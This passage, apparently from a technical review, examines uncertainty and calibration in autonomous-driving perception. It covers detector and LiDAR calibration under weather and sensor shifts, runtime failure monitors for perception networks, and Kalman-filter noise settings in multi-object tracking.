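Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. Performance fell most at night. The table shows results for three of the detectors in per cent, with those on clear BDD100K images before the arrow and those on ACDC night images after it. Accuracy is mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

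| Detector | Mean average precision | Pedestrian recall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 25.1 | 1.6 → 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 → 27.8 | 59.2 → 39.0 | 20.2 → 25.6 |
| DETR | 28.0 → 10.4 | 55.0 → 31.0 | 43.8 → 57.9 |

YOLOv8n lost more than half of its accuracy, yet its calibration error fell slightly. It missed about 620 of the 829 pedestrians in the night images, but these misses did not affect the calibration error. The share of its pedestrian detections that were wrong also fell, from 31% by day to 27% at night. Mahin and colleagues interpret the low calibration error as reliable confidence under changing visibility. That is fair for the boxes the detector produced, but a planner could not tell from their scores that the detector had missed three out of four pedestrians.

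Faster R-CNN's calibration got worse in the dark. For cars, the share of wrong detections rose from 52% to 82%, while recall fell only from 81% to 69%. DETR was so inaccurate even in daylight that its results probably reflect how it was trained more than how darkness affects transformers.

The comparison also changes the dataset along with the weather. YOLOv8n scored 60.8% in fog, slightly above its result on clear BDD100K images. Fog is unlikely to help a detector, so the foggy ACDC scenes were probably easier in other ways. Some classes also had few examples, with only 22 trucks and 57 buses in the night images.

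*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reduces this problem by making a related comparison within BDD100K. At a score threshold where a YOLOv8x detector missed 20% of objects on clear days, it missed 28–36% at night. Lowering the threshold enough to bring the night miss rate back to 20% produced 43–117 false alarms per image. Many of the missed objects therefore had boxes, but with scores so low that false detections vastly outnumbered them.

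Patel and Jung studied confident errors in rain using real LiDAR recordings from nuScenes. Here they measured uncertainty as 1 minus the average confidence of the four networks, with a network's confidence set to 0 if it found nothing. They used daylight scenes without rain to choose a threshold meant to keep wrong detections to at most 10% of accepted detections in an average frame. The table compares clear weather with rain at that threshold.

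| Measure | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections before the threshold (%) | 33 | 42 |
| Wrong detections among those accepted (%) | 12 | 17 |
| The same share, averaged over frames (%) | 9 | 17 |
| AUROC of the uncertainty | 0.844 | 0.856 |

The uncertainty separated right from wrong as well in rain as in clear weather, but confident errors still became more common. Let w be the share of all detections that are wrong, and let the threshold accept a fraction a_w of the wrong detections and a_c of the correct ones. The share of wrong detections among those accepted is then:

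w·a_w / (w·a_w + (1 − w)·a_c)

If wrong detections are accepted 0.28 times as often as correct ones in both conditions, an increase in wrong detections from 33% to 42% of the total raises their share of accepted detections from 12% to 17%, which matches the measurements. The uncertainty estimates filtered out errors no worse in rain, but there were more errors to filter out. The average over frames rose further because of how the errors were spread across frames. For instance, more of them may have fallen in frames with few accepted detections.

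This result is based on little independent data. Each part of the experiment contained only 9 to 12 rain scenes, and frames from the same 20-second scene resemble one another. When Patel and Jung counted scenes instead of frames, they could not tell whether the limit held in rain. At their chosen error probability, showing that at most 10% of accepted detections are wrong would take at least 36 independent scenes with no accepted errors. The rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic.

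Simulated weather removes such differences because researchers can compare the same recording with and without it. *Calib3D* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested MinkUNet, a network that assigns a class to every LiDAR point, on altered recordings from nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with labelled points. The table gives the calibration error in per cent, before and after temperature scaling.

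| Simulated condition | nuScenes, before | nuScenes, after | SemanticKITTI, before | SemanticKITTI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fog | 5.5 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| Snow | 13.8 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Missing beams | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Crosstalk | 13.6 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Different sensor | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Temperature scaling barely helped under any of these conditions, in line with the 2019 findings. Snow was the worst weather on nuScenes and fog the worst on SemanticKITTI, so results from one dataset can't establish which kind of weather is more dangerous. Simulation isolates the effect of whatever change the simulator makes, but synthetic fog may not reproduce wet lenses, spray from other cars or the way people drive in fog.

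Kong and colleagues also tested three networks on real bad-weather recordings from SemanticSTF and found calibration errors of 5.3–5.9%. But they had trained the networks on the same dataset, so this test does not measure how a system responds to weather it hasn't encountered.

Distance causes overconfidence even in good weather. Kong and colleagues found that accuracy fell for distant points but confidence did not. They therefore modified temperature scaling so that the temperature increases with distance and is higher for points with high entropy. Across the eight simulated conditions on nuScenes, this lowered the average calibration error from 6.8% to 5.6%, while ordinary temperature scaling lowered it to 6.6%.

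### Missing, sparse and misaligned sensors

Heidrich and colleagues trained an occupancy network on normal nuScenes images. Under the simulated fog, snow and camera faults described earlier, its average IoU over classes fell by a third, from 0.210 to 0.141, but its softmax confidence hardly changed.

Feature density separated corrupted scenes from clean ones much better, but a threshold that caught 95% of the corrupted scenes would have flagged 56% of the clean ones. When only the front camera was faulty, the false-alarm rate for locating the affected region rose to 94%. A simple check that images are arriving would be a more dependable way to detect a camera that has failed completely, but fog or dirt on the lens is harder to detect because the images keep arriving.

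*LiDAR Distillation* (2022) notes that the LiDAR sensors on mass-produced vehicles often have fewer laser beams than those used to record the large public datasets. In tests by Kong and colleagues, missing beams barely changed the calibration error, which fell slightly on SemanticKITTI. This is only weakly reassuring, because the error covers only points that the sensor recorded. If only the missing beams would have hit a distant pedestrian, that pedestrian has no points and doesn't affect the result.

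A sensor that has moved can cause errors without making its data look unusual. *FlowCalib* (2026) examines what happens when a LiDAR is rotated by 3 degrees relative to the car. At 60 metres, this shifts every object sideways by about 3.1 metres, enough to move a pedestrian from the pavement into the car's lane. The shapes in the point cloud stay the same, so a detector is unlikely to report higher uncertainty. Kong and colleagues rotated their training scenes at random, a common practice that trains networks to treat rotated scenes as normal.

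*FlowCalib* also compared rotating the LiDAR with rotating the camera by the same angle in the opposite direction. Both rotations produced the same relative error between the two sensors but affected detection differently, and the paper concludes that the LiDAR's alignment with the car matters most. A check that only compares the two sensors could therefore detect the misalignment without showing how serious it is.

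### Adapting to a shift by minimising uncertainty

Some methods respond to a shift by updating the network while the car is driving. New data collected while driving has no labels, so these methods often adjust the network to make its outputs less uncertain, on the reasoning that networks tend to be both more accurate and more certain on familiar data. But lower uncertainty does not itself make an answer correct, and Hu and colleagues found that minimising it directly can damage a detector.

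Their detectors estimate depth in several ways. One head predicts the distance directly, and others calculate it from geometric cues such as an object's apparent height. Each head i outputs a depth d_i and an uncertainty σ_i, and the detector combines them in a weighted average. If the weights are inversely proportional to the uncertainties, the combined depth is:

d = Σ (d_i / σ_i) / Σ (1 / σ_i)

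Without labels, nothing penalises a head for lowering σ_i while its estimate stays just as wrong. Hu and colleagues found that the direct head's uncertainty fell much faster than that of the other heads, because no geometric constraint limited it. The direct head then dominated the average, and the detector lost the benefit of having several estimates.

Suppose the direct head estimates a car's depth at 30 metres and two geometric heads estimate it at 24 and 26, each with an uncertainty of 1 metre. The combined depth is 26.7 metres. If adaptation lowers the direct head's uncertainty to 0.05 metres and the geometric heads' to 0.8, the direct head gets 89% of the weight and the combined depth becomes 29.4 metres. The average uncertainty has nearly halved, although the three depth estimates are unchanged. If the car's true depth is 25 metres, the error has grown from 1.7 to 4.4 metres.

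Minimising class entropy has a different weakness. For a single yes-or-no score s with raw score ℓ, the entropy H changes as follows:

dH/dℓ = −ℓ · s(1 − s)

Reducing entropy pushes scores above 0.5 towards 1 and scores below 0.5 towards 0. On its own, this would make a real pedestrian with a score of 0.3 even easier to discard. In a full network, though, changes for one object also affect others. Hu and colleagues observed that high scores rose sharply while low ones hardly improved, so the detector kept missing difficult objects.

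Hu and colleagues' alternative gives uncertain objects more weight during adaptation. It also encourages neighbouring parts of a surface to face in similar directions, but only inside boxes whose class is fairly certain. They report that this raised average precision for cars by 2.2 points across 13 simulated corruptions of KITTI. On real nuScenes recordings, with shifts between day and night and between sun and rain, they report an average gain of 18% over existing methods.

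These are gains in accuracy. A confident false detection could still influence the adaptation, because the method selects regions by their certainty. Any method that trains a network to be more certain also makes its uncertainty less useful as a warning signal, so a runtime monitor would need evidence that the adaptation does not optimise, such as data from a second sensor.

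## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from network activations

A runtime monitor can check the detector's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output. If a frame produces activations unlike any from the training data, the network may not have learned to handle that frame, even if its confidence scores are high.

Most activation monitors leave the detector unchanged and follow the same procedure. Engineers choose a layer, run the training set through the trained network and reduce each frame's activations to a short vector, for example by averaging each channel of a feature map. They store a description of these vectors. On the road, the monitor computes the same kind of vector for each new frame, scores how poorly it fits the description and raises a warning if the score exceeds a threshold.

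### On/off patterns

The idea of storing activation patterns goes back to Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron is either on (1) or off (0) for a given input. For each class c, the monitor stores the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. It then adds every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons:

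Z_c = { p : H(p, p′) ≤ γ for some stored pattern p′ }

H is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. The monitor warns if a new pattern lies outside Z_c. With 21 neurons and γ = 3, one stored pattern covers 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns.

The monitor stores the set of patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that branches on one neuron at a time. A lookup takes at most one step per monitored neuron, however many patterns the set contains. These diagrams become impractical above about 200 neurons, so Cheng and colleagues monitored only the neurons with the largest effect on the class score. Their traffic-sign monitor used 21 of a layer's 84 neurons and covered only the stop sign, one of 43 classes. They also tested a monitor on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

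The published percentages fit 240 traffic-sign images and 10,000 digits, which gives these counts:

| Test | γ | Images with a warning | Misclassified among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0 | 79 (32.92%) | 8 (10.13%) |
| Stop sign | 3 | 11 (4.58%) | 6 (54.54%) |
| Digits | 0 | 766 (7.66%) | 82 (10.70%) |
| Digits | 2 | 60 (0.60%) | 19 (31.66%) |

On traffic signs with γ = 3, the monitor warned on 4.58% of inputs, and 54.54% of those (6 of 11) were misclassified. With so few warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 28% to 79%. These figures don't show how many errors passed without a warning. Raising γ can only remove warnings, and the monitor flagged eight misclassified images at γ = 0, so it missed at least two at γ = 3. It may have missed others at every setting. The network's error rate of 3.27% doesn't give the total number of errors for stop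 signs because it covers all 43 classes.

The network misclassified 119 of the 10,000 digit images (1.19%). With γ = 2, the monitor caught 19 of these errors, or 16%. With γ = 0, it caught 69% but raised almost 13 times as many warnings.

### Value ranges, distances and densities

On/off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron responds. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe monitors that store the range of each neuron's activation a_i over the training data, plus a small margin δ:

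m_i = min a_i − δ,  M_i = max a_i + δ

The monitor warns if any neuron's activation leaves its range. A variant uses the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each neuron's activation a_i and warns if |a_i − μ_i| exceeds 3σ_i for any neuron. With 256 independent Gaussian neurons, about half of all familiar inputs would break at least one of these limits, so some versions tolerate a set number of violations. Activations also need not be Gaussian, and while the limits contain 99.7% of a Gaussian distribution, they are guaranteed to contain only 89% of an arbitrary one.

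Separate ranges also miss unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Activations of (2, 2) and (2, −2) both stay within three standard deviations, but the second pair is very unusual because the neurons normally rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes the covariance matrix Σ into account:

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

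It gives 2.1 for the first pair and 8.9 for the second.

A single Gaussian has one centre, though. If daytime and night-time frames form two clusters, the point halfway between them can look the most normal even if no training frame lies there. A Gaussian mixture allows several centres, and the monitor uses −log p(a) as its score:

p(a) = Σ_k π_k N(a; μ_k, Σ_k)

The weights π_k sum to 1. Normalising flows, which Query2Uncertainty uses for recalibration, can represent more complicated shapes but need a pass through another network.

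For d activations, n stored training frames and K mixture components, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Memory | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns, decision diagram | Depends on the patterns | Up to d steps |
| On/off patterns, plain list | n·d bits | n·d bit comparisons |
| Value ranges | 2d numbers | 2d comparisons |
| Mahalanobis distance | d + d(d + 1)/2 numbers | d² multiplications |
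| Gaussian mixture, no correlations | K(2d + 1) numbers | K·d operations |
| Nearest neighbours | n·d numbers | n·d operations |
| Flow or learned predictor | The network's weights | One network pass |

A graphics processor can compare a pattern with a long list in parallel, so the plain list is often practical despite its size.

### TRIM and other learned failure predictors

The monitors above need only normal data, but a learned failure predictor also needs examples of the detector's mistakes. A basic version is trained with cross-entropy on frames labeled by whether the detector missed an object.

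TRIM (October 2026), the monitor for missed road users, uses a variant of this loss that gives more weight to hard examples. Yatbaz and colleagues took activations from the first and second blocks of CenterPoint's backbone, with 128 and 256 channels, and from its neck, a later stage with 256 channels that combines features at different scales. For each channel they computed the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles across the feature map, which gives 5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200 numbers per frame. A small convolutional network then processes these numbers for four consecutive frames, which span 1.5 seconds, without using any future frames.

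The monitor was trained on 560 nuScenes scenes, tuned on 140 and tested on 150. The baselines were CenterPoint's highest confidence score, that score averaged over four frames, and the distance to the 50 nearest training frames without a miss. The last column gives the share of frames without a miss that raise an alarm when the monitor catches 95% of frames with a miss.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms (%) |
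|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score | 0.436 | 95.7 |
| Average confidence over four frames | 0.423 | 95.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.617 | 87.4 |
| TRIM, first block | 0.661 | 83.8 |
| TRIM, second block | 0.694 | 80.5 |
| TRIM, neck | 0.637 | 89.8 |
| TRIM, first and second blocks | 0.704 | 75.9 |
| TRIM, all three | 0.692 | 82.7 |

The best version's false-alarm rate falls to 50% when it catches 80% of the frames in which CenterPoint misses an object, and to 24% when it catches half of them. Predicting a miss half a second ahead worked about as well as detecting a current one. This may be a weaker result than it seems, because CenterPoint often still misses the same object half a second later.

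The best version's temporal network has about 419,000 parameters and runs in 0.16 milliseconds on a CPU. Computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card. The nearest-neighbour baseline would have to store 19,467 frames, or about 250 megabytes at four bytes per number.

TRIM's definition of a miss is lenient. An object counts as found if a detection of the right class with a score above 0.1 lies within 3 metres of it. Autoware's score threshold for CenterPoint is 0.35, so a vehicle using that threshold could discard the detection of a pedestrian who is labelled as found in TRIM's training data.

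Earlier monitors for LiDAR detectors examined one frame at a time. Yatbaz and colleagues report that, for these monitors, early backbone layers were more informative than the final one, probably because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse point clouds. TRIM's results are partly consistent with this, since activations from the neck worked worst, but those from the second block worked better than those from the first. Some earlier monitors also filtered activations by location to focus on safety-critical regions, whereas TRIM's statistics discard location. The new tests compare TRIM with a single-frame version of itself but not with those monitors, so they don't show whether using multiple frames helps more than keeping location.

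The best layer also varies between datasets. Keser and Knoll's camera monitor learns how much weight to give each of four backbone layers. With Faster R-CNN, the second layer got 50% of the weight on KITTI and the third got 67% on BDD100K, while the first got almost none on either. The monitor has 1.8 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for two earlier monitors that use only the last layer.

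Some of the monitor's false alarms on KITTI came from frames where the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that had no labels. Keser and Knoll think these alarms show that the monitor can expose gaps in the annotations. But an alarm is supposed to mean that the detector missed something, and the detector had found these objects, so the missing labels don't make the alarms correct.

### Foundation models as input monitors

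A monitor can use activations from a network other than the detector. Vision foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of images, and their features may capture differences that a driving network has learned to discard. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these models with Cityscapes as the normal data.

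Their simplest score is the average cosine similarity between a new feature vector f and the n training vectors:

c(f) = (1/n) Σ_i f·f_i / (‖f‖ ‖f_i‖)

The paper describes the exact score's computation time as growing with n, the number of training vectors, and offers similarity to the mean vector as a faster substitute. But engineers can compute the exact score just as quickly by scaling every training vector to length 1 and storing the average of the scaled vectors. Running the foundation model on every frame is likely to take far more computation than either calculation.

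The best combination was Grounding DINO's image encoder with a normalising flow. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images it accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16 |
| Artificially inserted objects | 2 |
| Light simulated fog | 36 |
| Dense simulated fog | 0 |
| Simulated raindrops on the lens | 0 |
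| Real rain | 35 |
| Real snow | 4 |
| Indian streets | 0 |

Its AUROC was at least 0.95 on four of these shifts. The best of seven methods based on a driving network reached 0.98 in dense fog but only 0.45 on inserted objects. Some of the advantage may come from the type of network, because one of the same type trained on ordinary labelled photographs scored 0.86 to 0.99. The perfect result on Indian streets may also be misleading, since a different camera could be enough to tell the two datasets apart.

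*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) predicts when a detector will miss a person by comparing the detector's features with those of a foundation model. The comparison is meant to catch failures in which the detector's own features look normal.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A detector may find every pedestrian in a city it has never seen, then miss one behind a parked van on a street from its training set. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs. They define a network's scope as the inputs it handles correctly, where f(x) is its output and Ω(x) the right answer:

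D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

This set depends on the network, whereas the training distribution does not.

Their example of brightened photographs shows how much detecting novelty can differ from detecting errors. An image classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images and 80.4% of the moderately brightened ones. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 of each and rejects exactly the brightened ones. It rejects 804 correct outputs and 196 wrong ones, and accepts the 63 errors on original images. It therefore catches 76% of the errors, but about four out of five of its warnings are unnecessary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise describes out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that the training set often contains inputs that the network gets wrong.

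The Indian street scenes show the same problem in driving. The Grounding DINO monitor would have rejected almost all of them, although a segmentation network still reached a mean IoU of 43.6% on them. When Keser and colleagues kept only the 25% of images most similar to Cityscapes, the mean IoU rose to 49.4%. The network was therefore more accurate on familiar images, but discarding three quarters of the images raised the mean IoU by only 5.8 points.

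*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared novelty, learned predictors and ordinary outputs as signals of failure in two systems. LaneSegNet maps lanes from camera images, and it failed if the lanes it found were off by more than 0.5 metres on average. VAD plans the car's path directly from camera images, and it failed if the path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's or caused a collision that the human had avoided. The figures are AUROCs.

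| Information used | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of image features | 0.679 | 0.500 |
| Novelty of bird's-eye-view features | 0.729 | 0.526 |
| Learned predictor, internal features | 0.780 | 0.844 |
| Learned predictor, outputs | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| Learned predictor, both | 0.811 | 0.890 |

For VAD, the outputs also include the car's own motion and the driving command. Novelty was almost useless for predicting VAD's failures. The learned predictors did much better, but adding internal features to the outputs gave no measurable improvement. This comparison favours the output monitor, because VAD's failures are defined partly by the planned path, which is itself an output. However, the output monitor also did better (0.818 against 0.780) at predicting whether the car would touch the road boundary, even though it had no map.

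These results don't establish whether the same holds for missed pedestrians, because the LaneSegNet test leaves out missed lanes and VAD is a planner. Keser and Knoll's detector results are mixed. With DETR, activations gave an AUROC of 0.912 on KITTI, compared with 0.854 for confidence scores, but on BDD100K the difference was only 0.805 to 0.798. TRIM's tests did not include a predictor trained on the full list of detections, which would have been a stronger baseline than the highest score.

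### Consistency checks between sensors and modules

Consistency checks compare outputs with each other or with known facts, so they work even if a supplier keeps the network's internals secret. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, divide the image into regions and record where each class appears in the training labels, and at what sizes. Their monitor warns if the network detects a pedestrian in a region where the labels contain none. A second check tracks objects without regard to class and warns if an object's label suddenly changes from car to van. Chen, Cheng and colleagues report a success rate of 84% on KITTI at about 20 frames per second. The first check still tests for novelty, so it can flag a correct detection of a pedestrian in an unexpected place, who may be the one the car most needs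 to avoid.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many such checks in a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the modules and outputs it involves. One of the paper's algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. If the LiDAR and fused object lists agree with each other but not with the camera's, the simplest explanation is a single camera fault. In simulations with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the monitors typically ran in under 5 milliseconds and, in some scenarios, gave enough warning to stop the car before a crash.

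Diagnostic graphs can identify the faulty module, which a frame-level activation monitor can't do. But they work only if some of the outputs are right. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman also point out this limit in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. For instance, comparing camera and LiDAR detections would not reveal the pedestrians that both detectors missed in the nuScenes comparison by Cao and colleagues. An activation monitor could in principle still react to such a frame, though TRIM's false alarms show how hard this is in practice.

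### Why thresholds may not transfer

Engineers often set the threshold so that the monitor catches, say, 95% of known failures, but that rate may not hold for new kinds of failure. The Grounding DINO monitor rejected every image with simulated raindrops on the lens but accepted 35% of images with real rain. A team that tuned it only on simulated drops would have overestimated its performance in real rain.

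A threshold that works for one training run may not work for another, even on the same data. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the best version of TRIM three times from different random starting points. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it caught an average of 66% of the frames with a miss, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs, although its AUROC varied by only 0.003. With DETR on KITTI, Keser and Knoll's monitor had a higher AUROC than one using only the last layer, but at the thresholds used it overlooked 21% of the frames with a miss, while the last-layer monitor overlooked 6%.

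Engineers therefore need to recheck the threshold whenever they retrain the detector or the monitor. To estimate how well the threshold will work on unanticipated failures, they can leave one condition, such as rain, out of the tuning data and test on it.

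## Carrying detection uncertainty into tracks

A variance head gives each box its own uncertainty, but forecasters and planners mostly use tracks. Many trackers use a fixed value instead of the detector's variance.

### Predict, match and update

A Kalman filter keeps an estimate x of an object's state, such as its position and velocity, together with a covariance P. For each new frame it first predicts:

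x⁻ = Fx,  P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q

F is the motion model, often constant velocity, and Q is the process noise, which allows for braking and turning. The tracker then matches the predictions to new detections. For a matched detection z, the filter updates the track:

K = P⁻Hᵀ(HP⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
x = x⁻ + K(z − Hx⁻),  P = (I − KH)P⁻

H selects the parts of the state that the detector measures, and R is the covariance of the detector's errors. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the detection. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, lists Gaussian noise with zero mean and known covariance among the filter's assumptions.

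Suppose the predicted distance to a pedestrian has a variance of 1 m², and the detector's true error variance is also 1 m². The actual variance after an update with gain K is (1 − K)² + K², whatever value of R the developers used to compute K.

| R used by the filter (m²) | Gain | Reported standard deviation (m) | Actual standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
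| 4 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Setting the measurement noise covariance R to a quarter of its true value increases the estimate's error as much as setting it to four times that value, but only the smaller setting makes the filter overconfident. The filter computes its error covariance P without using the measured errors, so the update doesn't correct the mistake.

AB3DMOT, a widely used baseline, sets the noise covariances in its Kalman filter by multiplying an identity matrix by a hand-chosen number. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues, 2020) instead calculates R, the measurement noise covariance, from the detector's errors on the nuScenes training set and Q, the process noise covariance, from the accelerations of labelled objects. Average multi-object tracking accuracy (AMOTA), which combines misses, false tracks and identity switches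 over a range of recall levels, was 56.1% with these values and 41.7% with default ones. Because R is calculated over the whole dataset, a clearly visible pedestrian still gets the same R as a half-hidden one. *CDKF-Track* (2026) learns the Kalman gain from data instead of setting the noise by hand.

### Matching with uncertain boxes

Many trackers match boxes by overlap, which fails for small objects that move more than their own width between frames. Chiu and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis distance m, described earlier for activation monitors, between the detection z and the prediction Hx⁻, with covariance HP⁻Hᵀ + R. Pedestrian AMOTA was 75.5% with this distance and 66.7% with the best overlap threshold they tried.

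R therefore affects which detection updates a track, as well as how strongly. If a detection lies 1.5 metres from a prediction with a variance of 0.25 m², m is 2.1 when R is 0.25 m² and 1.3 when R is 1 m². A tracker with a limit of 2 would accept the detection only when R is 1 m².

A large R can also cause wrong matches. Suppose a precise detection, with an R of 0.25, is 1 metre from a prediction, and a vague one, with an R of 9, is 3 metres from it. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.41 and 0.99, so the tracker prefers the vague detection. *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the negative log-likelihood from box training, with R as the variance. The scores are then 1.3 for the precise detection and 1.6 for the vague one, and the tracker prefers the lower score.

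Lee and Waslander's UncertaintyTrack uses predicted box covariances in two-dimensional tracking. It discards boxes whose corner uncertainty is large relative to the box, uses the predicted covariance in the Kalman filter's measurement noise covariance R, and adds a last round of matching with boxes enlarged to cover their uncertainty. On BDD100K, it cut identity switches by 19% for both baseline trackers, ByteTrack and OC-SORT. Tracking accuracy (MOTA), averaged over classes, rose from 32.5% to 35.1% for ByteTrack and from 27.0% to 30.1% for OC-SORT.

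Most of the gain came from the enlarged boxes. Adding only the predicted covariance to the filter left ByteTrack's accuracy at 32.4%, slightly below the baseline. Lee and Waslander suspect this is because the true errors are not Gaussian. With BayesOD, a weaker detector, the full method lowered ByteTrack's accuracy from 16.6% to 12.1% and more than tripled its false positives, although OC-SORT improved. The baselines lacked learned appearance features, and on the BDD100K test set, trackers with such features had far fewer identity switches.

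Sometimes two detections fit a track about equally well. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, give each candidate k a weight w_k and combine them:

Σ = Σ_k w_k Σ_k + Σ_k w_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

Here μ is the weighted average position. The first sum measures uncertainty about each candidate's location, and the second measures uncertainty about which candidate is the right one. For two equally likely candidate pedestrians 1 metre apart, the second sum adds 0.25 m² of variance along the line between them. However, μ then lies midway between them, where there may be nobody. Clustering causes the same problem for ensembles.

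### Starting and deleting tracks

Trackers commonly use the detection's covariance as the starting covariance of a new track. If this covariance is too small, the next detection of the same object may fall outside the matching limit, causing the tracker to start a second track.

Trackers often decide when to start or delete a track by counting matches and misses. Chiu and colleagues start a track after three consecutive matches and delete it after two consecutive misses. This rule suits a reliable detector, but in the night images described earlier, YOLOv8n found only about a quarter of the pedestrians. If misses were independent, the chance of detecting a pedestrian in three given consecutive frames would be under 2%.

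An existence probability e can take the detector's reliability into account. If the detector finds a real object with probability p, then after a miss Bayes' rule gives:

e′ = e(1 − p) / (1 − ep)

If the probability e that an object exists starts at 0.9, two missed detections reduce it to 0.08 when the probability p of detecting an existing object is 0.9, but only to 0.69 when p is 0.5. A pedestrian who is hard to detect in the dark would therefore keep a track that the counting rule deletes. This helps only if developers know p for the current conditions. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but repeated misses of the same hidden person are not.

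### Testing a filter's consistency

A filter is consistent if its covariance matches its real errors. The usual test is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES):

NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e

In this formula, e is the vector of errors. For a consistent filter, the average equals the number of quantities in e, and a higher average means the filter is overconfident. In the example with R = 0.25, the average is 0.68/0.2 = 3.4 instead of 1.

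*CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) applies this test to nuScenes tracks built from CenterPoint detections. It gives each class its own Q and R and aligns both with the object's heading, since cars change speed more easily than they move sideways. The errors cover nine quantities, so the ideal NEES is 9. The last column shows how often NEES exceeded a limit that a consistent filter would exceed 5% of the time.

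| Noise settings | AMOTA (%) | Identity switches | Average NEES | Above the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Q and R for all classes, both tuned | 73.3 | 226 | 1,902.5 | 96.1 |
| Per class, both tuned | 73.8 | 208 | 2,092.3 | 93.8 |
| Per class, Q tuned, R from measured errors | 73.5 | 190 | 20.4 | 24.6 |

The most accurate version was overconfident, with an NEES of 2,092. If all its standard deviations were wrong by the same factor, they would be about 15 times too small.

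The tuning method helps explain this. The team searched for the Q and R with the highest AMOTA, but AMOTA can't determine the scale of the covariance. Dividing Q, R and the starting covariance by 100 leaves every gain unchanged, and the tracker matches boxes by overlap, so the tracks and AMOTA stay the same while NEES rises a hundredfold. Taking R from measured errors sets the scale and lowers AMOTA by only 0.3 points. Differences that small may not carry over to new data anyway, because the team tuned and tested on the same validation set.

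### Calibration and tracking accuracy

*CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) examined whether better-calibrated detections lead to better tracks, using pedestrian tracking with several fixed cameras rather than driving. A small network predicts R for each detection from cues such as estimated depth, box shape and confidence score. The paper compared this network with a hand-tuned rule based on depth, the same rule multiplied by one fitted number, and a rule that raises R when confidence is low.

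The table shows results on WildTrack, a seven-camera outdoor dataset, with one of the paper's three trackers. NEES here is calculated for the detections and divided by the number of dimensions, so the ideal is 1. IDF1 measures how well tracks keep the right identity. The degraded results are averages over six conditions, including synthetic weather and image noise.

| Source of R | NEES, clean | IDF1, clean (%) | NEES, degraded | IDF1, degraded (%) |
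|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth rule | 0.45 | 95.5 | 0.86 | 75.8 |
| Depth rule, rescaled | 4.00 | 91.2 | 7.67 | 73.2 |
| Confidence rule | 1.47 | 84.4 | 2.73 | 75.4 |
| Learned | 1.13 | 89.6 | 1.58 | 77.6 |

On clean images, the learned R was the best calibrated, but two rules with worse calibration gave better tracks. On degraded images, the learned R gave the best tracks, although the depth rule had the best NEES. This test covered only 40 frames (20 seconds). When Roberts and colleagues repeated it on five time windows and averaged over three trackers, the learned R's MOTA was only 0.4 points below the depth rule's on clean images, and its IDF1 was 2.6 points higher on degraded ones. Results were mixed on MultiviewX, a more crowded synthetic dataset.

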